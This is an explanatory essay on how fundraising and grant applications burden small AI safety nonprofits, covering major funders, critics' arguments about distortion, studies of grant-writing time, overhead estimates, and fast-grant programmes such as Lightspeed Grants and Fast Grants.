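# The cost of fundraising and grant applications for small AI safety nonprofits

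## Why do critics say that fundraising drains small AI safety organizations?

AI safety nonprofits are charities that work to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Some do technical research, some work on policy, and others train newcomers or run the forums and venues where researchers meet. A small one might have one employee or ten, as there is no official cut-off. It sells little or nothing, so it pays wages from grants and gifts, and when a grant ends the director has to find another.

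Small AI safety organizations have few funders to turn to. By far the largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking funding, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at about $400 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving takes applications but usually finds grantees through its own research, which does little to help groups its staff have not heard of.

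The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is less than a tenth of that size. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies most of its money, and invited judges called recommenders advise him on how to divide it. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders and $34.92 million to distribute, according to SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes smaller grants, of $5,000 to $200,000, to individuals and new projects. In *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, a fundraiser praises LTFF's taste but complains that it has historically been poor at responding.

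That leaves individual donors, who may soon matter much more. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Even a well-known group can depend on one of these sources. Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The sources may also be linked. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. If so, a crash in AI companies would hurt an organization's first-choice funder and its fallback at the same time.

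Directors of small nonprofits do the fundraising themselves mostly because their groups cannot afford to hire someone else to do it. Balsa Research, a small policy group led by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, works on American shipping law, not AI, but it has published its numbers. Its latest fundraising letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Giving Tuesday*, gives a typical income of around $100,000 a year and a full cost of about $150,000 for one analyst. A group that size cannot hire a professional fundraiser without becoming mostly a fundraising organization. Funders also want to know who is doing the work and what the group would do with more money, and the director is the person who can answer.

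### Mowshowitz's argument

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for donors, Mowshowitz (2025) says that applying for money and "justifying your existence" is miserable and takes time. Even after applying, people worry about running out of money and plan their projects around the next time they will have to defend them. They also start to think about how their work will look to funders. This favours legible projects, meaning ones whose purpose and importance an outsider with little time can easily see. It also makes ambitious projects risky, because they may have nothing to show by the next deadline.

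He writes that all this is at best a constant distraction and by default "a severe warping effect", and that it is worst for the "creatives and nerds" who do a lot of the best work. If he is right, a funding system based on applications does the most harm to the people it is most meant to support.

Others make the same complaint. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, launched a grant platform called Lightcone Commons in 2026, and its website describes applicants who approach dozens of funders one by one and reframe the project for each. (Lightcone is advertising an alternative, so some allowance is in order.)

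The critics' point about outsiders with little time has the most direct support. SFF asks each recommender for a nominal 30 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports more than 200 applications in that year's round, so 30 hours would allow at most nine minutes for each. He spent more than 30 hours and still felt short of time. Another recommender, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, describes a one-hour first pass over some 150 to 200 applications, or roughly 20 seconds each. Nobody can weigh a strange research idea in 20 seconds, so applicants who know this have good reason to write proposals, and perhaps to plan research, that a reader can judge quickly.

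Mowshowitz's complaint combines two claims that are better considered separately. He argues that fundraising takes time and attention away from the work, and that it changes which work people choose to do. Either could be true without the other. A director who spends two months a year on applications may still run exactly the programme she believes in, while a researcher who fills in one short form a year may have dropped her best idea because it would look odd on the form.

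Researchers could settle the claim about hours by counting the time per application, the applications per grant, and the weeks of waiting. To test the claim that fundraising distorts the work, they would need a comparison, ideally of the same people with and without secure funding. Mowshowitz offers neither in that passage. He argues from experience and from academic science, where he thinks a similar problem does huge damage.

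Shorter forms, or forms that several funders share, save hours but do much less to reduce distortion, because someone still judges even a four-question application. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's 2026 post asked whether applicants should study the kind of project that usually wins funding, or whether that would count as gaming the system.

The limited evidence for distortion comes from testimony and from funders' own rules. The researcher Dan Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition". Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, runs a fund with more than 2,000 individual contributors that requires grantees to have a "legible theory of change" and a public case that appeals to a wide range of donors. This requirement is reasonable for a fund with so many contributors, but it is also the pressure that Mowshowitz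 describes. *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a 2026 call for people to make grants at their own discretion, mentions projects that are "too small, too weird, off-topic" for professional grantmakers to support in their day jobs.

The pressure is real, but this evidence doesn't measure how many people changed their plans because of it, and not every such change is a loss. Buck Shlegeris, replying to Braun, was glad of some ambitious work but thought that mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering what happens inside neural networks) had probably been pretty bad for the field. His reasons were that its researchers could have done other work and that an ambitious mood had, he thought, made the research itself worse. On that view, funders who discourage ambitious work sometimes help the field.

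Mowshowitz has been on both sides of grantmaking. He had been an SFF recommender three times when he wrote the 2025 post, and four times by 2026. Anonymous donors pay him to write, with essentially no conditions, and he says he feels no pressure to make his work legible to them. He also raises money for Balsa, which he puts first in his own list of charities. He is open about all of this, and tells readers that he is fine and that they should feel no pressure to give to him. Still, his main example of a successful unconditional grant is his own, and a donor who had funded ten writers and got nothing from nine of them might reach a different conclusion.

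Mowshowitz returned to the subject in 2026 to discuss the new AI money. He expects that by default much of it will go to "legible, safe choices" and cautious intermediaries, and will miss weird or small organizations. He proposes a better common application system, Lightcone Commons, for which he is a paid evaluator. In December, he told readers that he had not had time to update his guide to nonprofits that season.

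### The remedies and their difficulties

The boldest of the 2025 remedies is the unconditional grant, which requires no project, deliverable or report from the person or organization that receives it. Mowshowitz recommends it for individuals whom the donor already knows and who would use the freedom to attempt something great. It addresses both problems because recipients don't have to fill in a form or please a judge. He also urges donors to fund work that they understand and others do not, arguing that the obviously good opportunities have probably already been funded.

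Donors who give without applications still have to choose whom to fund, and people notice how they choose. In his account of the 2021 Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round, Mowshowitz warned that even these grants change how a community behaves. If money goes to people whom donors know and admire, those who want funding have to work at becoming known and admired instead of writing applications.

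Mowshowitz describes the same danger from the donor's side. He says Tallinn created SFF largely so that Tallinn could truthfully tell people the decisions were out of his hands, and stop wondering whether everyone he talked to was fundraising. *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, by James, a grantmaker who supports animal welfare and other advocacy groups, gives a similar account. People suddenly wanted to "catch up" with him, agreed with him more and laughed at his jokes. He began to suspect the motives even of people he had known before he became a funder.

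Unconditional grants between acquaintances could replace application forms with donor courting, where researchers build personal relationships in the hope of gifts. This seems unlikely to help the awkward and unworldly researchers whom Mowshowitz most wants to protect.

James raises a more serious objection, about accountability. A company that serves its customers badly runs out of money, but a nonprofit that achieves nothing can continue as long as its leaders can "tell a compelling story to donors". A funder that doesn't require reports gives up one of the few checks on this. Nonprofits rarely close voluntarily. James gives the example of one that did, the Maternal Health Initiative, whose founders concluded that the programme they had spent almost two years on brought little benefit. They counted themselves lucky to have had only three employees at the time. James wants funders to be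 tougher, and he endorses the rule of Kevin Starr, of the Mulago Foundation, that nobody should fund a group that makes no credible attempt to determine its own impact.

Mowshowitz could reply that this counts just as much against applications. If storytelling helps bad nonprofits survive, then pitches are a poor test of quality, and requiring more of them won't improve the test. That seems right, but it supports better scrutiny rather than no scrutiny.

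How much the scrutiny can improve depends on the kind of work. James thinks that anything really useful should be measurable, at least through intermediate milestones, but one commenter doubted it. The doubt has some merit in AI safety research, where an idea may take years to prove useful and usually will not. A funder who insisted on measured impact there would get more research whose impact can be measured, which is the distortion Mowshowitz was complaining about.

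Mowshowitz's partial answer is for donors to reward people for exceptional past work, then give them the benefit of the doubt on the next project instead of making them prove their cost-effectiveness every year. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up what looked like most of his net worth when he left OpenAI so that he could keep his right to speak about the company. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under this approach, donors would still scrutinize people, but they would have finished work to judge. It doesn't help newcomers, who have no record yet and still need an income. Someone also has to have noticed the past work, so people would still need to make their work legible to others, though later and perhaps to a lesser degree.

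Modest overfunding, the least radical of the proposals, means giving an organization somewhat more money than it strictly needs so that its director can stop fundraising for a while. The obvious drawback is that this leaves less money for other organizations. James has heard of rejection rates as high as 90–95% from people who run open applications, and Mowshowitz would have liked to give the organizations he chose in the 2026 SFF round far more than the round had to spend.

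A surplus eases the pressure on a director to raise money only if the organization saves some of it. Balsa, which usually took in about $100,000 a year, received $280,000 in 2025 and hired a full-time analyst in May 2026. By December, according to the letter in Mowshowitz's *Giving Tuesday*, it needed $250,000 to carry on mostly as it was and add a part-time editor, and hoped for $650,000. Hiring was a good use of the money, but it added a continuing salary, and the next fundraising target went up. Mowshowitz remarked in 2025 that everyone seems eager to double their headcount.

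Finally, Mowshowitz wants donors to stop insisting on being the funder of last resort, who gives only if a project would otherwise fail. This practice rewards recipients for putting their best projects at risk, though it can seem prudent to a donor who doesn't want to pay for something that will happen anyway. Suppose a group has $200,000 and two projects that cost $200,000 each, one excellent and one middling. If the director funds the excellent project first, the last-resort donor sees only a middling project in need and declines. If she funds the middling one first, the donor pays for the excellent one to save it, and both go ahead. Mowshowitz adds that organizations able to run lean or protect their core work lose out in the same way.

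This habit encourages letters like those James receives, in which groups tell him that they will have to lay off staff, or may collapse, without his money. His funding does not change, and the groups neither lay off staff nor collapse. He says such groups lose a lot of credibility with him.

Mowshowitz tells these donors, "Stop it." He calls what they do defecting, in the game-theory sense of gaining at the expense of those who cooperate. The habit lasts because the gain is real. Lightcone Commons explains that investors in companies want to be first because early money buys the most equity per dollar, whereas donors want to be last because they have more left for the causes only they care about if others pay first. When several donors reason this way about the same project, they end up in donor chicken, each waiting to see whether another will fund it. If only one donor follows Mowshowitz's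 advice, that donor may simply be saving money for another who does not.

In *Lightcone Commons*, his announcement of the platform, Oliver Habryka (2026) proposes a rule to replace the appeal to conscience. When two funders in a round want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000. Donors in the round then gain little by holding back, but those who have not joined can still wait to see what the round leaves unfunded.

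## How much time does fundraising take, and is that time lost?

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI safety organizations about how long their applications take, how much of a director's week goes to fundraising, or how many months they wait for an answer. The available evidence is funders' estimates, testimony from a few leaders, and studies of university scientists, who raise money under rather different conditions.

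The largest funder has raised its estimate of how much time potential grantees spend on an investigation, the stage at which a grantmaker questions a group about its plans and budget. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, used to tell them to expect an investigation to last one to three months and take 2–10 hours of their own time. Coefficient Giving now estimates around 20 hours. Either the process has grown or the old figure was too low. Both figures are a funder's guesses about other people's time, and both cover one investigation by one funder. A group that approaches several funders, or has to renew every year, spends a multiple of that.

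Applicants may find that forms take longer than funders think. In an online discussion, Austin Chen, who founded the open funding platform Manifund, guessed that one of Open Philanthropy's forms would take between three hours and two days. Matt Putz, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought the small project they were discussing would have needed far less than two days. Chen also said that EA Funds, which runs LTFF, tells applicants how long its form should take, and that he always takes much longer.

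Waiting times are better documented. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives LTFF's median response time as 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, raised by a few very long waits. LTFF went from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023, and its staff did not keep up. Chen reported that SFF once took about five months to decide on an application from Manifund for up to $1.2 million, and then granted $90,000. In earlier years it had taken two or three months.

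Part of the cause is a shortage of grantmakers. In a 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving expects each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year. A grantmaker directing that much money has little time to consider a group that wants $90,000.

A few large gifts can change how much of the year a nonprofit's leaders spend fundraising, though few small groups can count on such gifts. In December 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, ran its first public fundraiser in six years. It raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal, including $1.6 million in matching money from SFF. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), its staff then expected to spend a lot of 2026 raising money. In January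 an anonymous donor contacted MIRI and gave $2.9 million, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together, the two gifts were almost four times the amount raised from some 350 donors and the match.

### Apart Research in 2025

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons where people try AI safety research, and then helps the most promising participants turn their ideas into papers. In 2025 it nearly ran out of money. It asked for $954,800 on Manifund to cover a year's budget with eight full-time staff, and warned that its existing funding would end in June. It had raised about $680,000 in the previous 12 months.

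In a forum post titled *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a donor who had given Apart about $300 asked whether it had lost a big grant and why it had no reserves. Apart's fundraising campaign then had 21 days left and had raised $346 on Manifund.

One of Apart's leaders replied that Apart could get money for specific research projects fairly easily, but depended mostly on Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF for its general work of training people. It had felt confident about LTFF because it had outperformed its previous grant. Apart said its application was the second-highest rated of those its LTFF investigator handled, and that LTFF turned it down only because the fund was short of money and the request was large. Apart blamed the last-minute appeal largely on late decisions by funders, which it called normal in the field, and on limited engagement from Open Philanthropy.

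The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) publicly disclosed its shortage when it announced its round for early 2025, telling applicants that there were more good projects than before and much less money for many of them. It also postponed most of its existing promising applications to that round. Apart's leaders accepted some of the blame, saying they should have kept better track of their funders' finances and should not have planned their growth by extrapolating from their income between 2022 and 2024.

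Acting on several of their other lessons would take more time. They wanted to be in San Francisco and London more often to talk to funders face to face, because they tended to hear funders' doubts only after the decision, too late to address them. They also planned to publicize their results more widely and to approach donors outside AI safety, which they expected to take about two years to produce results. This is sensible advice for one organization, but if every organization follows it, they all spend more time with the same few grantmakers, who have no more money than before.

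In the same reply, Apart's leaders said that the fundraising burden AI safety groups complain about is heavier in other fields. Most well-known nonprofits there have large teams that only raise money, and they court wealthy donors for years. Some of their fundraisers earn $1.2 million a year because they bring in much more. Apart's leaders thought that early money from Moskovitz had sheltered AI safety groups from this. They were also grateful for the funders they had, whom they compared favorably with the Ford Foundation and Google's charitable arm, which they said took a year to respond and gave no feedback.

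During the fundraiser, Apart Research said that its co-founder Esben Kran had become chairman and interim chief executive. His main task was to find a successor, and he was also building Seldon, a for-profit sister company. Apart Research survived, but by November 2025 it had only about four full-time staff, half the number in the campaign budget. It was asking for money again, including $80,000 to $100,000 for each of three possible hires. It was also holding its biggest hackathon yet, with more than 1,000 participants, and it reported that it had missed out on a second paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, because it lacked capacity.

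Slow funders were only partly to blame for this. Apart had expanded on optimistic assumptions, and its chief executive was moving on to something else. The case is good evidence that a late refusal can endanger a working organization. It is much weaker evidence of how many hours fundraising takes, because Apart's leaders did not report the hours they put into the campaign, saying only that nonprofits generally spend an "immense amount of time" on such things.

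### What studies of scientists found

Academic researchers have counted their hours more carefully. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists who had recently applied to US federal agencies for grants. The lead investigator spent an average of 116 hours on the latest proposal, and the co-investigators spent an average of 55 hours between them, including background reading and data analysis. Together, that is at least a month of full-time work.

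In a survey, scientists who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to win the grant, which suggests that many applicants could have stopped sooner. However, the respondents were volunteers recalling their own hours, and people with weak ideas may work longer to make up for them, which would hide any benefit from the extra work. The survey also doesn't show that a proposal written in an afternoon would have done as well, since nearly all the respondents put serious effort into theirs.

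Scientists who submitted more proposals received more funding, so it may be sensible for an individual to write more of them and polish each one less. Von Hippel and von Hippel calculate that if each proposal has a 20% chance of success, someone who submits one a year has a 51% chance of winning nothing in three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and someone who submits two a year has a 26% chance. Past winners did better. Among 50 respondents whose records allowed the comparison, 17 of the 35 with a recent grant won another in 2012, compared with one of the 15 without.

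Time spent on a proposal is not necessarily wasted if the proposal fails. The respondents mostly agreed that writing proposals improved their scientific thinking, and Myers (2024) builds a more hopeful argument on that possibility in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*. He analysed forecasts by 2,640 American professors who expected to do both research and fundraising. On average, they expected to spend about 7 hours a week on fundraising and 20 on research over the next five years.

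Among professors with similar expected grant income and similar other duties, those who planned more fundraising did not plan significantly less research. By contrast, 10% more teaching and administration was associated with nearly 3% less research. Myers argues that this is because writing a proposal is partly research, and cites a 2018 survey in which scientists said that 38% of their time on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship.

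This result warrants caution because only 3.3% of the invited professors completed the survey, and nobody checked the hours they forecast. A professor with an exciting idea may also plan more of both fundraising and research, which would hide a conflict between them. Myers tried to correct for this by using differences between fields in how much money an hour of fundraising brings in. He again found no significant effect, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest loss of research time. Some of his simpler models show a loss of five to seven minutes of research for each extra hour of fundraising. If research and other duties really stay the same, the extra hours presumably come from evenings and weekends.

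His theoretical model shows when application work is worthwhile. Suppose n identical scientists compete for one grant worth v, and each has a chance of winning equal to their share of the total effort. In equilibrium, each puts in effort that costs v(n − 1)/n², for a total of v(n − 1)/n. With ten scientists and a $100,000 grant, that is $9,000 each and $90,000 in all. Awarding the grant by lottery would avoid that effort and, because the scientists are identical, produce an equally good winner.

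Myers then supposes that the effort of applying does some public good, because applicants work out ideas they can use or share even if they lose. If each unit of effort costs the applicant c and benefits the public by w, the contest now beats the lottery exactly when w is greater than c. When some ideas are better than others and reviewers rank them imperfectly, fiercer competition still makes the contest more productive only if the by-products of applying are valuable enough. He concludes that funders should ask for work that is useful before any money arrives, such as sharpening a research question or designing a study.

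The 116-hour figure does not carry over to a nonprofit with five staff, since federal proposals are far longer than anything Coefficient Giving asks for. The lack of a link between effort and success may well carry over, at least for written applications, because an SFF recommender with only minutes for each one can hardly reward a fortieth hour of polishing. Apart's leaders believed that conversations with funders were different, and they may be right, but neither study measured conversations.

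Myers's result is harder to apply to small nonprofits. Most of his professors have tenure or are on track for it, so they are unlikely to lose their own jobs over a failed proposal, whereas a director whose application fails may have to lay off colleagues. Professors also think mostly about research when they write proposals. A director's fundraising includes budgets, testimonials and meetings, and she learns very little from rewriting the same plan for a fourth funder. Writing the first draft of a new programme might pass Myers's test, w greater than c, but most of the later work probably would not.

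### An invented example

Application overhead is the total amount that all applicants spend on seeking grants. In a hypothetical funding round, sixty organizations compete for twenty grants of $100,000 each, and an hour of their time is worth $100. If each organization spends 40 hours on its application, the overhead is $240,000, or 12% of the $2 million awarded. If each spends two hours, the overhead is $12,000, or 0.6%.

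A rate of $100 an hour may be too low for a director's time. Open Philanthropy's *Grant investigation policy* allowed some teams to compensate groups that were turned down after putting in a lot of time. These teams could pay up to $2,500 for the first 2–10 hours and up to $250 for each hour after that. The table applies both rates to the same invented round. Its last two rows use Coefficient Giving's 20 hours and the 171 hours that the scientists and their co-investigators spent.

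| Hours per applicant | Cost at $100 an hour | Cost at $250 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12,000 (0.6% of awards) | $30,000 (1.5%) |
| 40 | $240,000 (12%) | $600,000 (30%) |
| 20 | $120,000 (6%) | $300,000 (15%) |
| 171 | $1,026,000 (51%) | $2,565,000 (128%) |

Each applicant is still right to apply. In the 40-hour round, a director spends $4,000 of time for a one-in-three chance of $100,000, worth about $33,000 on average. Applying is worthwhile for her as long as her chance is better than 4%. But there are only twenty grants, so the other applicants lose whatever she gains by entering. Unless her project is better than the one it displaces, the field gains nothing from the time she spent. If organizations kept entering until the odds fell to 4%, 500 would apply, and together they would spend $2 million of time to win $2 million in grants.

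Overhead is also proportionally higher for small grants, because a form takes about as long to fill out whatever the amount. The project that Chen and Putz discussed was due to receive $5,000 from Open Philanthropy. If its organizer had spent two working days on the form, Chen's highest guess, that time would have been worth $1,600 at $100 an hour, nearly a third of the grant.

These sums overstate the loss by ignoring the value of planning. If 38% of the work was useful anyway, as the scientists in the 2018 survey said, the loss in the 40-hour round falls from $240,000 to about $149,000. But the sums also leave out donor meetings, progress reports and the wait for a decision. Open Philanthropy, for instance, commonly asked its grantees for an update every six months.

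For a small group, the wait for a decision may matter more than the time spent applying. Apart put the minimum cost of keeping its research and events going for three months at $238,700. Open Philanthropy told applicants for more than $500,000, on its application form, to expect a three-month wait. A group of Apart's size would therefore need about $240,000 in reserve to keep operating while it waited for one decision.

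## What did Lightspeed Grants and other fast programmes achieve?

Fast Grants, the best-known attempt to speed up grantmaking, funded research on COVID-19 rather than AI safety. The economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, launched it in April 2020. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), they write that the application form took under 30 minutes and that they promised a decision within 48 hours. The US National Institutes of Health typically takes 200 to 600 days.

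The founders of Fast Grants expected a few hundred applications at most, but received 4,000 in the first week. In total, they received more than 6,000 applications, raised over $50 million and made over 260 grants. The first decisions came within 48 hours, though later rounds took up to two weeks.

Twenty reviewers, most of them early in their careers, spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each, or four to eight minutes per application in total. A project could win if one or two reviewers thought it very much worth funding, even if others disagreed. Their job was easier than an AI safety grantmaker's. Only scientists who ran their own labs or research programmes and were already working on COVID-19 could apply, so reviewers spent little time assessing whether an applicant could do research at all. The founders doubt that more reviewing would have changed many decisions, but they did not test this.

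When Fast Grants' founders surveyed recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant sped it up by a few months. More than half said they spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications. Nature's news report, *COVID 'Fast Grants' sped up pandemic science* (2021), gives 67% instead of 64% and puts the number of respondents at 80.

The survey also bears on Mowshowitz's claim that fundraising changes what people work on. Of the respondents, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding freely, and 81% said their research would become more ambitious. The question was hypothetical, but the AI safety testimony includes no figures on this.

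The founders surveyed only grant recipients, who had reason to be grateful. Nobody asked the thousands of rejected applicants whether they did the work anyway, and if many did, the 64% is probably too high. The founders concede that most recipients might have found the money eventually, and their best guess is that some quite important work happened about six months sooner. Even with fast funding, few of the drug trials they supported took place, typically because university ethics boards were slow to approve them.

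### Lightspeed Grants

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, opened Lightspeed Grants in June 2023. He had been making grants for LTFF and SFF for more than five years, and thought their applicants deserved better than needlessly complicated forms and waits that could last months without an update. Donor chicken made the wait longer. Habryka thought the uncertainty was especially bad for small experiments, because someone might have to wait months to start a trial and months more to expand it.

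He also wanted to attract donors other than Tallinn. A new donor could fund friends, set up something like a foundation, or hand the money to LTFF and have little insight into what happened next. Lightspeed would let donors read the applications themselves and choose whose judgement to rely on.

The first Lightspeed Grants round offered $5 million, in grants of $5,000 to $5 million. Habryka said the form should take one to two hours. He knew that nervous applicants spend far longer than they need to, or put off applying, so Lightcone held a two-hour video session every Thursday where people could fill in the form together and ask questions. Applicants could edit their answers after submitting. One reader commented on *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* that they were delighted the form was highly compatible with LTFF's, which presumably spared people some rewriting.

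Another reader doubted that two hours was enough, because the form asked for a budget that included payroll or self-employment tax, and working out the tax alone could take longer. Habryka agreed, and told people in that position to apply anyway.

Most applicants would hear back in 30 to 60 days. Anyone who needed an urgent answer could request a speculation grant, which Lightspeed called a venture grant, and hear back within 14 days. Lightspeed used SFF's existing speculation grantors for these, and each could approve a grant alone. One reader thought the name "Lightspeed" should mean a response in about 24 hours.

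### How the S-process divides the money

Lightspeed took the method for its main round from SFF. The method uses software that lets funders and recommenders simulate many ways of dividing the money before they commit to one. Lightspeed had about five recommenders, whom it called evaluators.

Each recommender tells the software how much good another dollar would do for each project, at every level of funding. The software does not allow this value to rise as a grant grows, as an SFF developer explained in a reply to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*. Funders read the recommenders' reasoning and decide how much money each recommender will direct. The software then goes through four steps:

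1. It works out what each recommender would fund if she were the only one, spending her budget on the most valuable dollars first.
2. It finds the dollars that several recommenders have given to the same project, and refunds the duplicates in equal shares.
3. It spends each recommender's refund on whatever she would fund next, ignoring what the others are doing.
4. It repeats the process until the refunds are zero or very small.

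In Habryka's example, four recommenders each give a project $1,000. The project needs only $1,000 in total, so each recommender pays $250 and gets $750 back. In general, when k recommenders fund the same dollar, each pays 1/k of it.

An invented example shows how the S-process can avoid donor chicken. Anna and Ben have $100 each, and both most want to fund project P, which needs $100. Anna's second choice is project Q and Ben's is project R. If they act separately, they may both fund P, giving it twice what it needs, or each may wait for the other, leaving P with nothing. Under the S-process, each gives $50 to P, Anna's remaining $50 goes to Q, and Ben's goes to R.

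The rule reduces the temptation to hold back but does not remove it. If Anna hid her interest in P, Ben would pay for all of it and she would have $100 for Q. She would gain $50 this way, compared with $100 without the rule.

Funders can still change their totals or pull out after seeing the evaluations. Habryka said that the method relied on "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible assumptions". The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) wrote in its announcement of that year's grants that the S-process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. Fast Grants had much the same policy.

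### What the 2023 round delivered

Lightspeed received about 600 requests totalling around $150 million. Habryka thought that $15–20 million of these requests met the standard he had used at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund, and guessed that he would have found another $5–10 million with more time. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, according to SFF, almost twice what it had announced. The money was split among more than 90 recipients, in amounts from $1,000 to $493,000. Over 40 of them got less than $50,000, and long application forms are most wasteful for grants of that size.

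The round seems to have done much less to bring in new donors. The published list attributes all the Lightspeed money to Tallinn, who was already SFF's main funder.

JJ Hepburn and Habryka disagreed about whether Lightspeed's decisions came late. Hepburn had founded AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, and closed it largely because he did not want to be an applicant again. In a discussion collected under *Uncommon career advice*, he said the decisions took much longer than expected, though they were still pretty quick. Habryka replied that Lightspeed had generally kept to its timelines or overrun them only slightly. He remembered everyone hearing about a speculation grant within two weeks, and the main decisions coming at the deadline or perhaps a week or two later.

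Comments from 2023 partly support each account. The main decisions were due on 6 August but were late. Habryka explained that most rejections had gone out on time, but Tallinn had not yet decided how much to give or through which recommenders. Habryka had allowed a week for this and now expected it to take three. He had also made administrative mistakes while handling the volume of applications, and recommenders had to redo some of their numbers.

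That fits his later estimate of a week or two, but his memory of the speculation grants looks less reliable. On 29 July, 23 days after applications closed, Lightspeed emailed more than 200 people who had asked for a fast answer to say that the time for speculation grants was over and that it would decide their applications in the main round. One applicant who did get a yes within a week was still waiting for the money two months later. Habryka blamed legal and financial arrangements that Lightcone had not finished setting up, and offered advances to people who needed them.

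Hepburn argues that certainty matters more than speed. He considers an answer after 85 days when the funder promised 90 better than one after 35 days when the funder promised 30. By that standard, Lightspeed's clear date was an improvement on other funders' vague ones, and he praised Lightspeed's communication. On his view, though, Lightspeed would have done even better to promise a later date and keep it.

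### Why there was no second round

Habryka estimated that running the round took about eight months of staff time, and each of the five recommenders received $20,000. Much of the staff time was Habryka's own. He took no salary, but thought his time was worth about $700,000 a year to Lightcone. He said that Lightcone could not sustainably run more rounds without about $500,000 a year.

If the money Habryka wanted for running Lightspeed Grants paid for one $10 million round a year, it would be 5% of the money distributed. Fast Grants kept its overhead below 3%, with reviewers who worked fewer hours and a university centre that was already set up to make grants quickly. If 600 Lightspeed applicants each spent two hours on the form, and their time was worth $100 an hour, applying cost them $120,000 in total, or about a quarter of what Habryka wanted for running the programme.

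In the same exchange with Hepburn, probably in 2024, Habryka said that funding was one of the big bottlenecks for Lightspeed Grants, because "funding coordination work doesn't seem to pay well". Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would support only LessWrong, and later stopped supporting that too. The collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a large donor to AI safety, was also suing Lightcone, which made it harder for Lightcone to hand out millions of dollars.

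Open Philanthropy's own record, *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), broadly matches this account. It lists $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else. Habryka did not think the decision was crazy, since Tallinn was arguably better placed to pay for a system that distributed his own money. But Habryka said Open Philanthropy never asked what Lightspeed would cost, and turned it down after six months of delays. Moskovitz replied that he regretted the lost time and accepted a good deal of the responsibility.

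Lightspeed does not appear to have held another round. Habryka had said he was interested in restarting it, and in 2026 Lightcone returned to grantmaking under the name Lightcone Commons.

### Fast money in 2026

Several other programmes now offer quick decisions, mostly on small sums. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes Rapid Grants of up to $10,000 to people in its own community. It aims to decide in about five working days and may ask for a quick call if the request is above $5,000. Its first 77 grants totalled just over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most paid for computing power and access to AI models.

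The researcher Leo Gao makes grants of $10,000 each, and had made ten by July 2026. He launched the programme on the day he asked Austin Chen of Manifund for help with the logistics. Gao wants unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate over, and says he is tired of "academia grantspeak". He is trying to fix the distortion Mowshowitz complains about as well as the delay, though applicants will presumably learn to tailor their proposals to Gao's tastes too.

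Manifund lets people post proposals publicly, and regrantors, who have budgets to spend at their own discretion, can fund them. Chen has said that Manifund's commitment to moving money quickly came partly from watching Fast Grants. In Manifund's *Find funding, fast*, he advertised a related $1 million round at grantmaking.ai, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Applicants could import an existing Manifund proposal with one click, so the second application took them almost no time.

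Manifund can be quick if a regrantor takes an interest, but it does not guarantee that one will. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, written by a fundraiser, complains that people with budgets might never evaluate a proposal, and gives a rough visual estimate that about two-thirds of open proposals had no funding. Chen replied that regrantors had tended to make many of their grants in the last months of the year, so an applicant who posts in February may wait a long time.

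The same fundraiser praises the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, run by Jueyan Zhang, for its speed and responsiveness. The fund concentrates on emergency bridge funding, which supports organizations during a gap between grants, and is less useful to groups that need steady support. Apart faced such a gap in 2025, and Gao's first ten grants together would have covered less than half of Apart's minimum three-month costs.

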